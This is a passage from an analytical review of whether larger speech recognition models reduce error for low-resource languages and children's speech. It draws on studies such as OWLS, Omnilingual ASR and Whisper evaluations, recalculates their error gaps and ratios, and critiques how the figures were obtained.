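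## Checking low-resource languages

The best evidence that larger models help low-resource languages comes from OWLS, because all seven model sizes were trained on the same speech. Chen and colleagues report that average error on the 50 languages with the least training data, under 35 hours each, fell from 59% to 45% as the models grew from 1 to 9 billion parameters. They concluded that larger models can mitigate bias. But error fell by at least as large a proportion in languages with plenty of data, so the low-resource languages did not catch up in relative terms.

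### The gap between languages in OWLS

Chen and colleagues published error rates for all 102 FLEURS languages at every model size. The table shows the average rates for the 20 languages with the most training speech, from 199 hours (Turkish) to 73,000 hours (English), and for the 50 languages with the least. For some languages, the published rates are character error rates.

| Parameters | 20 languages with most speech (%) | 50 languages with least speech (%) | Absolute gap (points) | Error ratio |
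|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 23.3 | 58.7 | 35.4 | 2.5 |
| 9 billion | 17.6 | 48.1 | 30.5 | 2.7 |
| 18 billion | 17.0 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 2.6 |

The published 45% seems to belong to the 18-billion-parameter model, since the 9-billion one averages 48.1%. Between 1 and 9 billion parameters, error fell by 18% for the low-resource languages and 24% for the high-resource ones. Between 1 and 18 billion, it fell by 24% and 27% respectively. Even if the published figures are right, error fell by only the same 24% for the low-resource languages as for the high-resource ones.

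Whether that counts as mitigating bias depends on the measure. The absolute gap shrank by nearly eight points, but the error ratio rose slightly. Afrikaans alone can explain much of that rise. With 5.5 hours of training speech, its error went from 95.7% at 1 billion parameters to 152.2% at 9 billion, probably because of hallucination, then fell to 92.3% at 18 billion. Without Afrikaans, the ratio is 2.5 at 1 billion parameters and 2.6 at both 9 and 18 billion.

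The averages also hide large differences between low-resource languages. From 1 to 9 billion parameters, error in Malayalam fell from 43.1% to 23.5%, while in Luganda it fell only from 48.8% to 46.7%. The amounts of training speech were similar, about 14 hours for Malayalam and 10 for Luganda. Malayalam may have benefited from the 296 hours of Tamil, a related language, or the larger models may have become better at writing Malayalam script. Chen and colleagues did not test either explanation.

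"Low-resource" here means that the OWLS training data contains little speech in a language, even if more is available elsewhere. The 50 languages include Danish, Norwegian, Greek and Hebrew. The 9-billion-parameter model had a 63.3% error rate on Danish after training on 14.7 hours of it, but more Danish recordings would be easy to find. Error rates were similar for Kamba and Umbundu, for which someone may have to record new speech.

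An error rate of 45% is too high for most uses. In *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?*, Diallo, Diarra and colleagues (2026) say transcription services usually require an error rate under 10% and voice assistants under 15%. They add that at 47%, correcting a transcript may take longer than typing it from scratch. The lowest error for any of the 50 languages, at any model size, was 17.6%, for Swahili, which is still above the 15% limit for voice assistants.

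Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, argue that even modest accuracy can be valuable to a community, for example by making its oral archives searchable. In languages that build long compound words, word error rate can also make a transcript look worse than it is. In a Bambara example from Diallo and colleagues, a model got nearly every letter right but split compounds in the wrong places, which gave it a character error rate of 5.9% and a word error rate of 85.7%.

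### How much larger the models would have to be

The published figures for 1 and 9 billion parameters are enough to calculate a scaling exponent:

$$\alpha=\frac{\ln(59/45)}{\ln(9/1)}=\frac{0.271}{2.197}\approx 0.123$$

At that rate, each doubling of model size removes about 8% of the errors. Halving the error from 45% would take a model $2^{1/0.123}\approx 280$ times larger, or about 2.5 trillion parameters. Reducing it from 45% to 10% would take a model $4.5^{1/0.123}\approx 200{,}000$ times larger.

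This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because two points are too few to test the fit and the result is extremely sensitive to the inputs. If the 45% figure is for the 18-billion-parameter model, for example, the exponent drops to 0.094 and the two factors become about 1,600 and 9 million.

The formula has no error floor either, and the curve already seemed to be flattening. Average error fell by 3.3 points between 9 and 18 billion parameters, but four languages (Afrikaans, Irish, Hausa and Yoruba) account for 83% of that fall. Error for Irish dropped from 77.4% to 33.3% in this one doubling, after falling only 16 points over the previous five doublings. For the other 46 languages, the average went from 44.8% to 44.2%, a relative fall of 1.4%, compared with the 8% predicted by the exponent above.

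Averaging would cause some flattening even if every language followed a perfect power law, because the languages that improve quickly soon contribute little to the average and the slow ones dominate it. The calculation also assumes that a developer would train a model with trillions of parameters on the same 180,000 hours of speech, but anyone with the money for such a model would collect more speech too. The calculation is still a useful check on the claim that the next size up will make these languages usable, because no plausible exponent would reduce error from 45% to 10% in one or two doublings.

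### Learning from examples, mixed speech and translation

Larger OWLS models also did some things that smaller ones could not. Chen and colleagues tested all seven on Quechua, an indigenous language of Peru that was absent from the training data. Along with each recording to be transcribed, they gave the model up to three other Quechua recordings with transcripts. The model's parameters stayed the same, so it could only learn from the examples in front of it, which is known as in-context learning. These are character error rates for five of the models:

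| Parameters | No examples (%) | Three examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 36.9 | 34.5 |
| 1 billion | 41.8 | 31.8 |
| 4 billion | 40.4 | 31.8 |
| 9 billion | 38.3 | 27.4 |
| 18 billion | 41.3 | 28.1 |

Without examples, the smallest model had the lowest error. With three examples, the 9-billion-parameter model's error fell from 38.3% to 27.4%. Only the two largest models did better with three examples than with two.

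More than a quarter of the characters were still wrong, so this is a long way from a working Quechua recogniser. The method also needed more than three Quechua recordings. For each test recording, Chen and colleagues searched a pool of 150 transcribed ones for those that the encoder represented most similarly. The pool amounts to less than 18 minutes of speech, but someone had to record and transcribe it. The experiment shows that a larger model can get more out of a small amount of speech in a new language, but not that size can replace that speech.

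The benefits of larger models were uneven for code-switching, where a speaker mixes two languages in one sentence. Chen and colleagues tested models on bilingual volunteers reading sentences in 12 languages, with some words replaced by English ones. Error fell substantially with model size for some languages, mostly those written in the Latin alphabet, such as Portuguese, but not for Chinese and others with very different scripts. A program chose the English words at random from a dictionary, so the sentences may not resemble the way bilingual people actually switch.

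The clearest case where larger models failed to help was translation from Japanese into English. Chen and colleagues measured translation with BLEU, a score that rises as the output shares more words and phrases with a human translation. From English into German, the score rose from 16.6 at 1 billion parameters to 28.9 at 9 billion. Scores also improved with size for four of the five languages translated into English, all but Japanese. The models recognised Japanese well after training on 18,900 transcribed hours, with error falling from 9.2% at 1 billion parameters to 7.3% at 18 billion. But they had only one hour of Japanese paired with English, and Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models cannot overcome a basic lack of data for the task.

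All 50 low-resource languages had more than that hour of data for recognition, so the result doesn't contradict their improvement. It suggests that larger models stop helping below some minimum amount of data. Nobody has established that minimum for recognition, and it probably differs between languages.

### From USM and MMS to Omnilingual ASR

Before OWLS, Google and Meta had tried to cover many more languages by training on speech without transcripts, which is far easier to collect. An encoder can learn from such speech by predicting hidden stretches of a recording from the sound around them. It then needs fewer transcribed hours to learn to transcribe a language. In 2023, Google trained the 2-billion-parameter encoder of its Universal Speech Model (USM) on about 12 million hours of YouTube audio in 300 languages, then fine-tuned it on 90,000 transcribed hours in 100 languages. Meta's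 Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS), from the same year, has 1 billion parameters and covers about 1,100 languages. Much of its transcribed speech is religious readings, one of the few kinds of recording that exist for so many languages.

Meta extended this approach in November 2025 with Omnilingual ASR. Keren and colleagues trained encoders with roughly 300 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 4.3 million hours of speech, then fine-tuned them on transcribed speech in more than 1,600 languages. Over 500 of these languages previously had no speech recogniser. Each encoder comes in two versions, one using CTC and one with a 1.2-billion-parameter decoder like those in large language models.

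Language coverage grew much more than accuracy did. With a separate language model, MMS has an average character error rate of 6.3% on the 102 FLEURS languages, and the largest Omnilingual model, which has nearly eight times as many parameters, reaches 6.1%. The best version of USM has 6.5%. Keren and colleagues attribute Omnilingual's lead over USM largely to its bigger encoder, since they used less than half as much untranscribed speech. The MMS result casts some doubt on that explanation, because a 1-billion-parameter model did almost as well.

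Training data can matter much more than model size when a model was trained on little speech in a language. On the 81 FLEURS languages that Whisper also covers, the 300-million-parameter CTC model has a character error rate of 11.8%, compared with 22.6% for Whisper large-v3, which is about five times larger. Whisper does better on audiobooks in eight major European languages, where its error rate is 2.0% and the CTC model's is 4.1%.

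Keren and colleagues also compared the four encoder sizes, fine-tuning each with CTC on the same transcribed speech. The table gives average character error rates.

| Test recordings | 300 million (%) | 1 billion (%) | 3 billion (%) | 7 billion (%) | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, 8 European languages | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 39% |
| FLEURS, 102 languages | 12.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 38% |
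| Religious readings, about 1,100 languages | 7.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 58% |
| Newly collected speech, about 350 languages | 26.4 | 24.1 | 22.8 | 20.8 | 21% |

The religious readings improved the most, although most of their languages have little other recorded speech. Size can therefore greatly help low-resource languages when the recordings are clean and closely match the training data. The last row probably better reflects everyday use. Meta paid speakers of under-served languages to talk spontaneously, often in noisy places, and collected about ten hours per language. A model 20 times larger removed only a fifth of the errors on this speech, and the ratio of its error rate to that of the audiobooks grew from 6.4 to 8.3. Keren and colleagues warn against comparing error rates between such different recordings, and part of the ratio certainly comes from noise and speaking style. The change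 in the ratio is more informative than its level, and it shows that the relative gap widened with model size.

They also grouped languages by hours of transcribed training speech. These results are for the 7-billion-parameter encoder with the larger decoder:

| Hours of transcribed speech | Languages | Languages with character error below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 | 881 | 841 (95%) |
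| Fewer than 10 | 546 | 195 (36%) |

The average character error rate was 3.1% in the top group and 18.0% in the bottom one. Accuracy drops sharply below ten hours of speech, so ten hours is a reasonable first target for anyone collecting recordings. But reaching it doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because many languages in the middle group were tested on the same clean religious readings they were trained on.

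While tuning their method, Keren and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter CTC model on the language mix they later chose for the final models. Its error was 6.5% for the languages with the most speech and 23.1% for those with the least. The final 7-billion-parameter CTC model had errors of 3.7% and 18.6%. Error fell by 43% in the first group and 19% in the second, so the ratio of the second group's error to the first's rose from 3.5 to 5.0. This comparison is rough because the two models may differ in more than size, but the pattern matches the results on the newly collected speech.

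In the same tuning experiment, changing how often the model trained on each language and collection gave a similar improvement without extra parameters or recordings. The 1-billion-parameter model's error in the lowest-resource group was 26.4% when it trained on each language in proportion to its hours, and 20% lower, at 21.1%, when it trained on every language and collection equally often. Error in the highest-resource group also fell slightly. Keren and colleagues nevertheless chose a less extreme mix for the final models because equal shares raised error on noisier collections.

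New recordings made a much larger difference. Keren and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with and without the speech collected for the project. In languages with no other transcribed speech, the new recordings cut character error from 47.0% to 22.6%. In 13 languages that the other collections already covered, they cut it from 39.5% to 11.5%. The test speech came from the same project, which favours the model trained on it, but the drop in those 13 languages still shows that the older collections had prepared the model poorly for spontaneous speech.

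For languages outside the 1,600, Meta released a version that learns from examples, as OWLS did with Quechua. Keren and colleagues tested this by keeping 32 languages out of training. The best ordinary model had a character error rate of 26.3% on them, and ten examples lowered this to 14.4%. Half of the 32 were high-resource languages such as German, which has close relatives among the languages kept in training. The error rate may be higher for a language without such relatives.

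Meta's announcement of the models, *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), emphasises that the character error rate is below 10% for 78% of the languages. The result is less impressive when measured by word error rate. In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one of the Omnilingual models on African languages and compared the two rates. The character error rate was 43% of the word error rate in Tigrinya, where each written character stands for a syllable, and 17% in Shona. At those ratios, a character error rate of 10% means a word error rate of about 23% in Tigrinya and 59% in Shona.

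### African languages in 2026

Independent tests on African languages confirm that the larger Omnilingual models are usually more accurate, but the improvement varies enormously from language to language. Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026), in *AfriVox-v2*, ran three sizes of the CTC model on spontaneous speech in 14 languages. These are the word error rates for five of them and the average for all 14:

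| Language | 300 million (%) | 1 billion (%) | 7 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 15.2 | 9.7 | 7.8 |
| Kinyarwanda | 21.5 | 13.8 | 10.4 |
| Luganda | 48.3 | 42.8 | 42.2 |
| Hausa | 40.1 | 36.6 | 50.2 |
| Igbo | 44.6 | 39.5 | 45.9 |
| Average of 14 | 39.2 | 33.9 | 32.2 |

The larger model helped most with the languages that already had lower error. Error roughly halved for Swahili and Kinyarwanda but fell by only 13% for Luganda. Luganda's error went from 2.2 to 4.1 times Kinyarwanda's, and the absolute gap grew from 27 to 32 points. Because the absolute gap grew as well as the ratio, this is an unusually clear case of a larger model widening the gap between languages. Awobade and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included recordings similar to the Swahili and Kinyarwanda tests.

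Recognition of Hausa and Igbo got worse at 7 billion parameters. Awobade and colleagues don't explain this, and describe the effect of size as consistent. On older recordings, mostly of people reading aloud, the largest of the three models did best on both languages, so the problem seems to be with spontaneous speech. From 1 to 7 billion parameters, average error fell by 18% on the older recordings and by 5% on the spontaneous ones (11% without Hausa and Igbo).

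Sahara-v2 was the most accurate system in the test, with an average error rate of 23.8%. Its developer, Intron Health, had tuned it for African languages and also ran the test. The researchers listened to the recordings on which their best model did unusually badly and removed the faulty ones. That could favour Sahara-v2 a little, though probably not by the eight points that separate it from the largest Omnilingual model.

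Olufemi and colleagues tested spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, some of which had rarely been included in such tests. Without further training, the 7-billion-parameter Omnilingual model had an average word error rate of 52.3%, ranging from 21.8% for Malagasy to 85.2% for Wolaytta. On the 16 languages that MMS also covers, both models averaged 47.8%, although MMS has about a seventh of the parameters. Fine-tuning a smaller, 1.6-billion-parameter Omnilingual model on each language brought the average for all 19 down to 31.5%.

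Given ten transcribed recordings in each of seven languages, the version that learns from examples had an average error rate 19.4 points higher than the smaller fine-tuned models. The comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned models had trained on 25 to 190 hours of audio per language, but it shows how much accuracy a community gives up by relying on a large model and a few examples.

Model size made almost no difference in Bambara, a language of Mali. Diallo and colleagues tested 37 models on a one-hour studio recording of a man reading the Malian constitution. They included five sizes and versions of Whisper, which had not been trained on Bambara. All five had word error rates above 100%, from 106.8% for large-v2 to 123.2% for medium. The tiny model scored 112.7%, better than the 121.1% of large-v3, which has about 40 times as many parameters. Some of the output was in Arabic script,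 although the reference transcript uses the Latin alphabet. When a model has not been trained on a language, an error rate above 100% mostly measures how much nonsense it outputs, so the order of the models has little meaning.

The Omnilingual models had been trained on some Bambara and did much better, but their error didn't fall steadily with size. With the larger decoder, error was 63.3% for the 300-million-parameter encoder, 78.3% for the 1-billion and 62.6% for the 7-billion. A 114-million-parameter model built only for Bambara reached 48.3%. Diallo and colleagues concluded, "Model scale does not compensate for data scarcity." Their results support that for Bambara, but the test was narrow, with one speaker reading one legal text, and several of the researchers belong to the organisations that built the leading Bambara models.

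Zolkepli tested 28 multilingual models as released on 50 languages, 12 of which none of the models officially supported. On those 12, every model had a character error rate of at least 46%, including one with 32 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on at most 1,000 clips per language, the best model reached 11.7%. Zolkepli also trained the same designs from random starting values, and their error rates stayed at least 60 percentage points higher than the fine-tuned models'. Most of the fine-tuned models' accuracy therefore came from what they had learned from other languages, but they needed some speech in the new language before they could use that knowledge.

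### A larger language model for Hupa

In *Studying the impact of language model size for low-resource ASR*, Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux found one case where a larger model made recognition of an endangered language much worse. "Larger" has a different meaning here, because they used an older design that keeps the language model separate from the neural network that processes sound. They built the language model from more text but kept the neural network the same size. The language model was a trigram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the two before it.

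The endangered language was Hupa, an Indigenous language of North America. All the recordings were of one elder telling stories to linguists. A language model built only from transcripts of about six hours of this speech gave a word error rate of 43.7%. Adding 41,000 words from grammar books raised it to 60.2%. The researchers suspect that the books' formal text didn't match the elder's storytelling. That is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain why adding the same text to a smaller, more carefully checked set of her recordings barely changed the error, from 54.1% to 54.8%.

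More text helped some languages with many speakers. For Swahili, adding 29 million words, mostly news like the recordings, cut error from 30.2% to 25.4%. Error also fell for Iban and Bemba, but rose slightly for Wolof and Fongbe.

The Hupa result is therefore a warning about the text used to train a recogniser to predict words, not evidence that a neural recogniser with more parameters would do worse on an endangered language. For a language like Hupa, the only available text may be old grammars, religious works or field notes, and a recogniser trained on them may predict words and phrases that today's speakers don't use.

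## Checking children's speech

English-speaking children are under-represented, but recognisers otherwise handle English very well, so a larger model has plenty of adult speech to generalise from. Yet *Kid-Whisper* (Attia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the released Whisper models made three to five times as many errors on one collection of children's speech as on adult audiobooks, and six to ten times as many on another. Accuracy hardly improved beyond the medium-sized model.

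### Whisper's gap between children and adults

The first collection, MyST (My Science Tutor), contains recordings of 1,371 American pupils in grades three to five talking to a virtual tutor about science. The second, CSLU Kids, contains recordings of about 1,100 children from kindergarten to grade 10 reading aloud from a list of 319 words, sentences and strings of digits. The adult recordings are LibriSpeech's test-clean set. The table gives the multilingual models' error rates and the absolute gaps and error ratios calculated from them.

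| Model | Adults (%) | MyST (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio | CSLU Kids, scripted (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 7.49 | 21.16 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 74.98 | 67.5 | 10.0 |
| base | 4.98 | 18.54 | 13.6 | 3.7 | 40.20 | 35.2 | 8.1 |
| small | 3.39 | 14.06 | 10.7 | 4.1 | 25.15 | 21.8 | 7.4 |
| medium | 2.76 | 12.90 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 18.62 | 15.9 | 6.7 |
| large-v1 | 2.98 | 14.15 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 21.50 | 18.5 | 7.2 |
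| large-v2 | 2.82 | 12.80 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 17.22 | 14.4 | 6.1 |

From tiny to medium, the absolute gap shrank on both collections, but each doubling of model size raised the ratio by about 12% on MyST and lowered it by about 9% on CSLU Kids. These percentages follow from the scaling exponents over that range, which are 0.33 for the adults, 0.17 for MyST and 0.47 for CSLU Kids.

CSLU Kids also has a spontaneous part, in which each child recites the alphabet and then talks for a minute on an open topic, such as a favourite film. The ratio for this part rose from 7.6 with the tiny model to 13.4 with the medium model.

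*Adaptation of Whisper models to child speech recognition* (Jain, Barcovschi and colleagues, 2023) also compared Whisper sizes on children's speech and adult audiobooks. From tiny to medium, the ratio rose from 3.7 to 4.5 for MyST but fell from 2.8 to 2.3 for CMU Kids, in which American children read sentences aloud. In both studies, the ratio fell when the children were reading, as the adults were, and rose when the children were talking freely. Part of the widening gap on MyST may therefore reflect the difference between conversation and reading rather than age.

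*LibriSpeech* is therefore a poor benchmark for children's conversation. A fairer comparison takes children's and adults' speech from the same recordings, as *Evaluating the accuracy of automated processing of child and adult language production* does for preschool classrooms. The median error rate was 62.8% for the child wearing the recorder and 30.4% for teachers, a ratio of only 2.1, although these children were younger than the pupils in MyST.

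Error on the adult audiobooks also stopped falling beyond the medium model, so the levelling-off isn't specific to children. It also depends on the version of the large model. Large-v1 did worse than medium on every test set, but large-v2, which OpenAI trained for longer, did better than medium on all the children's recordings, though only barely on MyST. Large-v2 made 10% fewer errors than large-v1 on MyST, 20% fewer on the scripted part of CSLU Kids and 35% fewer on the spontaneous part.

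### Larger models and younger children

In 2025, Ying and colleagues extended the comparison to much larger models, using Whisper models from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters and OWLS models from 250 million to 9 billion. They tested all of them zero-shot on MyST, CMU Kids and OGI Kids (another name for CSLU Kids).

In both the Whisper and OWLS families, error on children's speech fell until about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off or rose. Whisper medium had the lowest average error in its family and did best on six of eight test sets, though these are the development and test portions of four sets of recordings and so are not fully independent. The contrast with adults is clearer in OWLS, whose average error on adult English was still falling between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Ying and colleagues concluded that models above 1 billion parameters may need specialised methods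 for children's speech.

They also published error rates by age for two sizes from each family:

| Model | Parameters | Ages 4–7 (%) | Ages 8–10 (%) | Ages 11–15 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 0.77 billion | 39.1 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Whisper large | 1.55 billion | 43.9 | 13.4 | 18.6 |
| OWLS | 0.5 billion | 57.2 | 23.6 | 23.2 |
| OWLS | 1 billion | 75.2 | 24.7 | 18.9 |

Moving from Whisper medium to large raised error by 12% for the youngest children and 22% for the oldest, and did not change it for the middle group. The ratio of the youngest group's error to the oldest group's fell from 2.6 to 2.4, but only because error rose by a larger percentage for the oldest.

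Doubling the size of OWLS cut error for the oldest children by 19% but raised it for the youngest by 31%, so the youngest children's error rate went from 2.5 to 4.0 times that of the oldest. On these figures, the smaller model in both families is the better choice for a reading app for six-year-olds. But an 18-point jump between neighbouring sizes, like the temporary jump for Afrikaans, is too erratic to extrapolate.

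The Whisper result is also weaker because Ying and colleagues don't specify which version of the large model they tested. They left out large-v3 because its training data differed, but call the model they used only "large". If it was large-v1, the rise in error could come from how OpenAI trained that version, since Attia and colleagues found it worse than medium on everything. OWLS doesn't have this problem, so the case for a plateau rests mainly on it, though training all the OWLS models with the same settings may have held back the largest ones.

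### Problems with the recordings

The standard collections of children's speech contain many faulty transcripts. In one of them, MyST, Attia and colleagues found transcripts attached to the wrong recordings and others that looked like the output of an older recogniser. To remove them, they ran Whisper large on the whole collection and discarded every recording with an error rate above 50% or fewer than three words. The filtering removed 9% of the test audio and cut the measured error from 26.2% to 14.2%.

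If the discarded recordings held 9% of the words, their pooled error rate must have been around 150%. A rate that high requires many extra words in the output. Some were probably hallucinations, and others were words the child said but the faulty transcript left out.

Ying and colleagues filtered MyST by the same rule, using Whisper large-v2. The rule can't distinguish transcription mistakes from Whisper's own recognition errors, so it probably removes some of the children whose speech is hardest to recognise. It also favours the model used for filtering, which would make the large model look better than it is. This bias therefore can't explain why the large model did not beat medium on MyST.

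Filtering makes error rates from different studies hard to compare. *Entropy-Aware Domain-Routed Mixture-of-Experts Speech-LLM Framework* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an error rate of 9.0% on MyST for Canary-Qwen, Nvidia's recogniser with a built-in language model. *KIRA* (Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues, 2026) reports 28.9% for the same model on a different selection of MyST recordings.

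Transcription conventions also affect the comparison between model sizes. The transcripts of CMU Kids and scripted OGI Kids give the text that the child was supposed to read, so a recogniser that corrects a mispronunciation is scored as correct. The transcripts of MyST and spontaneous OGI Kids include hesitations and repetitions, so leaving them out counts as an error. Whisper tends to leave them out because OpenAI cleaned up its training transcripts.

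If larger models tidy up speech more when they transcribe it, they should improve most on the scripted recordings, where the ratio of children's error to adult error fell. The difference between reading and conversation would also produce this pattern. Scoring one set of recordings against both kinds of transcript would show which explanation is right.

The age groups also differ in type of recording. In Ying and colleagues' results by age, MyST contributes only to the 8–10 group, while the other two groups come entirely from OGI Kids and CMU Kids. This may be why Whisper did better at ages 8–10 than at 11–15, though Ying and colleagues attribute that result to Whisper's undisclosed training data.

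Li (2026), in *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition*, found that the zero-shot error of the 0.6-billion-parameter Parakeet fell from 58.2% at ages 3–4 to 34.2% at 5–7 and 14.7% at 8–11, then rose to 41.1% at 12 and over. The oldest group's recordings were all single words, whereas the 8–11 group mostly read longer passages. After a small amount of added training on children's speech, error for the oldest group dropped to about 5%, lower than for any other group, so their voices were not the problem. Li warns against treating the differences between groups as effects of age alone.

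Shi and colleagues used only spontaneous speech from OGI Kids, which kept the type of recording constant. Canary-Qwen's zero-shot error was 25.0% at ages 4–7, 14.9% at 8–10 and 13.3% at 11–15. Younger children's speech is still harder to recognise, but the youngest group's error was only 1.9 times the oldest group's, compared with 2.6 times for Whisper medium in the mixed recordings.

Isolated words also make hallucination more likely, because they give the decoder little audio. Jain and colleagues tested Whisper on PFSTAR, a collection of words spoken by British children. The multilingual models had error rates of 160% for tiny, 100% for base, 112% for small, 81% for medium and 74% for large-v2. The English-only small model, which has a sixth as many parameters as large-v2, had an error rate of 39%.

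A CTC model with 317 million parameters, trained only on adult audiobooks, had an error rate of 8.6% on the same words. Part of its lead may come from text formatting, since Jain and colleagues didn't use Whisper's own normaliser. Attia and colleagues give this as the reason that study's MyST error rates are about twice their own. But formatting alone can't plausibly explain a difference of 65 points, so most of the words must be recognisable. Whisper's results on PFSTAR seem to depend more on how often each model writes words nobody said.

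The same thing could have caused the sudden rise for ages 4–7 in OWLS, because the scripted part of OGI Kids includes isolated words. Ying and colleagues give only total error rates, so confirming this would require a separate count of insertions.

### Why published error rates range from 11% to 80%

The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* gives error rates of 11 to 18% for children overall, 15 to 21% for ages 6–10 and up to 35% for ages 4–6. *The Evolution of an Innovative Online Task* reports 30 to 60%, even for models trained on children's speech. DrivenData reported 40 to 76% for children under six. These figures are compatible because they describe different ages, recordings and recognisers.

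| Recordings | Recogniser | Error (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Kids, ages 6–11, reading sentences | Whisper large-v2 | 12.7 | Jain and colleagues |
| MyST, ages 8–11, conversation, filtered | Whisper large-v2 | 12.8 | Attia and colleagues |
| OGI Kids, ages 11–15, spontaneous | Canary-Qwen | 13.3 | Shi and colleagues |
| OGI Kids, ages 4–7, spontaneous | Canary-Qwen | 25.0 | Shi and colleagues |
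| Several collections, ages 3–4, words and short phrases | Parakeet 0.6B | 58.2 | Li |
| PFSTAR, British children, words | Whisper large-v2 | 73.7 | Jain and colleagues |

The low range therefore fits school-age children speaking in sentences, and the high range fits preschoolers, isolated words and noisy rooms. Even DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* model, which was fine-tuned on children's speech, has an error rate of 31% at ages 3–4 and 10% at ages 8–11.

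The Learning Agency presents its figures as results for current systems, including Whisper. But the studies in its table date from 2020 to 2022 and concern methods for adapting recognisers to children, so the figures probably don't come from Whisper. Old figures can overstate or understate current error rates. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, from 2025, gives about 40% as the best error rate on read speech in CSLU Kids, but Whisper large-v2 had reached 17% on the scripted part by 2023.

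The recording can matter much more than age. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Whisper medium fine-tuned on Dutch children's speech. Its error rate was 5.5% on quiet recordings of children aged 7–11, mostly reading sentences, and 70.4% on noisy recordings of third-graders, mostly reading single words. The quiet recordings came from the collection used for fine-tuning, which helps explain the low error rate. The third-graders were also still learning to read and often broke words up or spelled them out.

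*How Speech Recognition Systems Struggle with Children's Voices* (Holmes, 2025) reports error rates for Whisper large-v2 on English spoken by children from several countries. Error was 74% for British children, 35% for Italian children and 30% for Swedish children. Native speakers are unlikely to be so much harder to recognise, so the recordings or the scoring must differ between the groups.

Speech recorded in daily life is even harder to recognize. A recorder worn by a small child also picks up sounds such as television, household appliances, clothing rubbing on the microphone, and adults and siblings talking over the child (Li, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood*). A developer can't predict error in a nursery from results on MyST, no matter how many model sizes were tested.

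### Audio-language models in 2026

Newer recognisers built on language models make fewer errors on children's speech than Whisper does, but they have improved about as much on adults' speech. In zero-shot tests by Shi and colleagues, Canary-Qwen had error rates of 9.0% on MyST, 16.3% on spontaneous speech from OGI Kids and 1.6% on LibriSpeech, which contains adult speech. These rates are 30%, 45% and 43% lower, respectively, than those for Whisper large-v2 in the study by Attia and colleagues. The ratio of child to adult error rose from 4.5 to 5.6 on MyST and fell from 10.4 to 10.1 on spontaneous speech. The two teams prepared the recordings differently, so small changes mean little, but there is no sign that recognition of children's speech is catching up with that of adults.

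Dong and colleagues ran seven recognisers zero-shot on the same 3,027 MyST recordings:

| Model | Parameters | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-base | 95 million | 28.80 |
| Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v2 | 0.6 billion | 14.91 |
| Parakeet-TDT-1.1B | 1.1 billion | 13.88 |
| Parakeet-CTC-1.1B | 1.1 billion | 17.77 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 1.55 billion | 38.12 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 2.5 billion | 28.87 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 8 billion | 19.77 |

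The models' ranking has almost no relation to their size. The two best models are among the smaller ones, and Canary-Qwen only tied with a model one twenty-sixth its size. The 8-billion-parameter Granite beat Canary-Qwen, but the two come from different developers and differ in much besides size.

Microsoft's Phi-4 multimodal model gives results similar to Canary-Qwen's on other collections. *TICL+* (Zheng, Yegorova and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2025) reports its zero-shot error as 12.8% on MyST, 16.2% on OGI Kids and 14.4% on stories retold by children aged 4–9. The error was 20.1% on sentences repeated by children aged 5–9, some of whom had developmental language disorders.

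*ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent benchmark, covers sounds from infants' cries to schoolchildren's speech. Its transcription results come from fine-tuned models, so they don't show how well released models recognise children's speech. On MyST, the error rate was 17.0% for Whisper base, 15.9% for small and 14.8% for large-v3. Large-v3 is 21 times larger than base, and its error rate was 13% lower than base's. On conversations recorded during autism assessments, the same three models had error rates of 55.9%, 59.9% and 40.2%.

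Feng and colleagues attribute the large model's lead to scale, though OpenAI also trained large-v3 on more speech than it used for the smaller models. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) also finds Whisper large more accurate than small on both children and adults in conversation. Neither comparison includes Whisper medium, so neither rules out that error stops falling at that size. In the second study, error depended more on the severity of a child's autism symptoms than on whether the child was over eight, so grouping results only by age would hide the effect of severity.

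ChildVox also tests two audio-language models whose encoders come from Whisper large-v3. On a smaller sample of MyST, Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of 13.3%, compared with 12.8% for Whisper large-v3, so adding a 7-billion-parameter language model brought no visible benefit. Audio Flamingo 3 had an error rate of 27.4%, partly because it often summarised a recording instead of transcribing it. For example, it produced "The electromagnet is not working." from one child's explanation of why an electromagnet needs electricity.

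The leading commercial models are largely missing from this research. Feng and colleagues tested two of Google's Gemini models, but only on tasks such as classifying sounds and judging pronunciation. They used only public datasets for this comparison, to avoid sending licence-protected recordings to an outside company. Nobody seems to have published zero-shot results on children's speech for several sizes of one current audio-language model, so it is unknown whether the plateau applies to that design.

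### Explaining the plateau

The simplest explanation is that nearly all the training speech comes from adults, so larger models help children only to the extent that they sound like adults. If so, error on children should level off while error on adults keeps falling. This happened with OWLS but not with Whisper on audiobooks.

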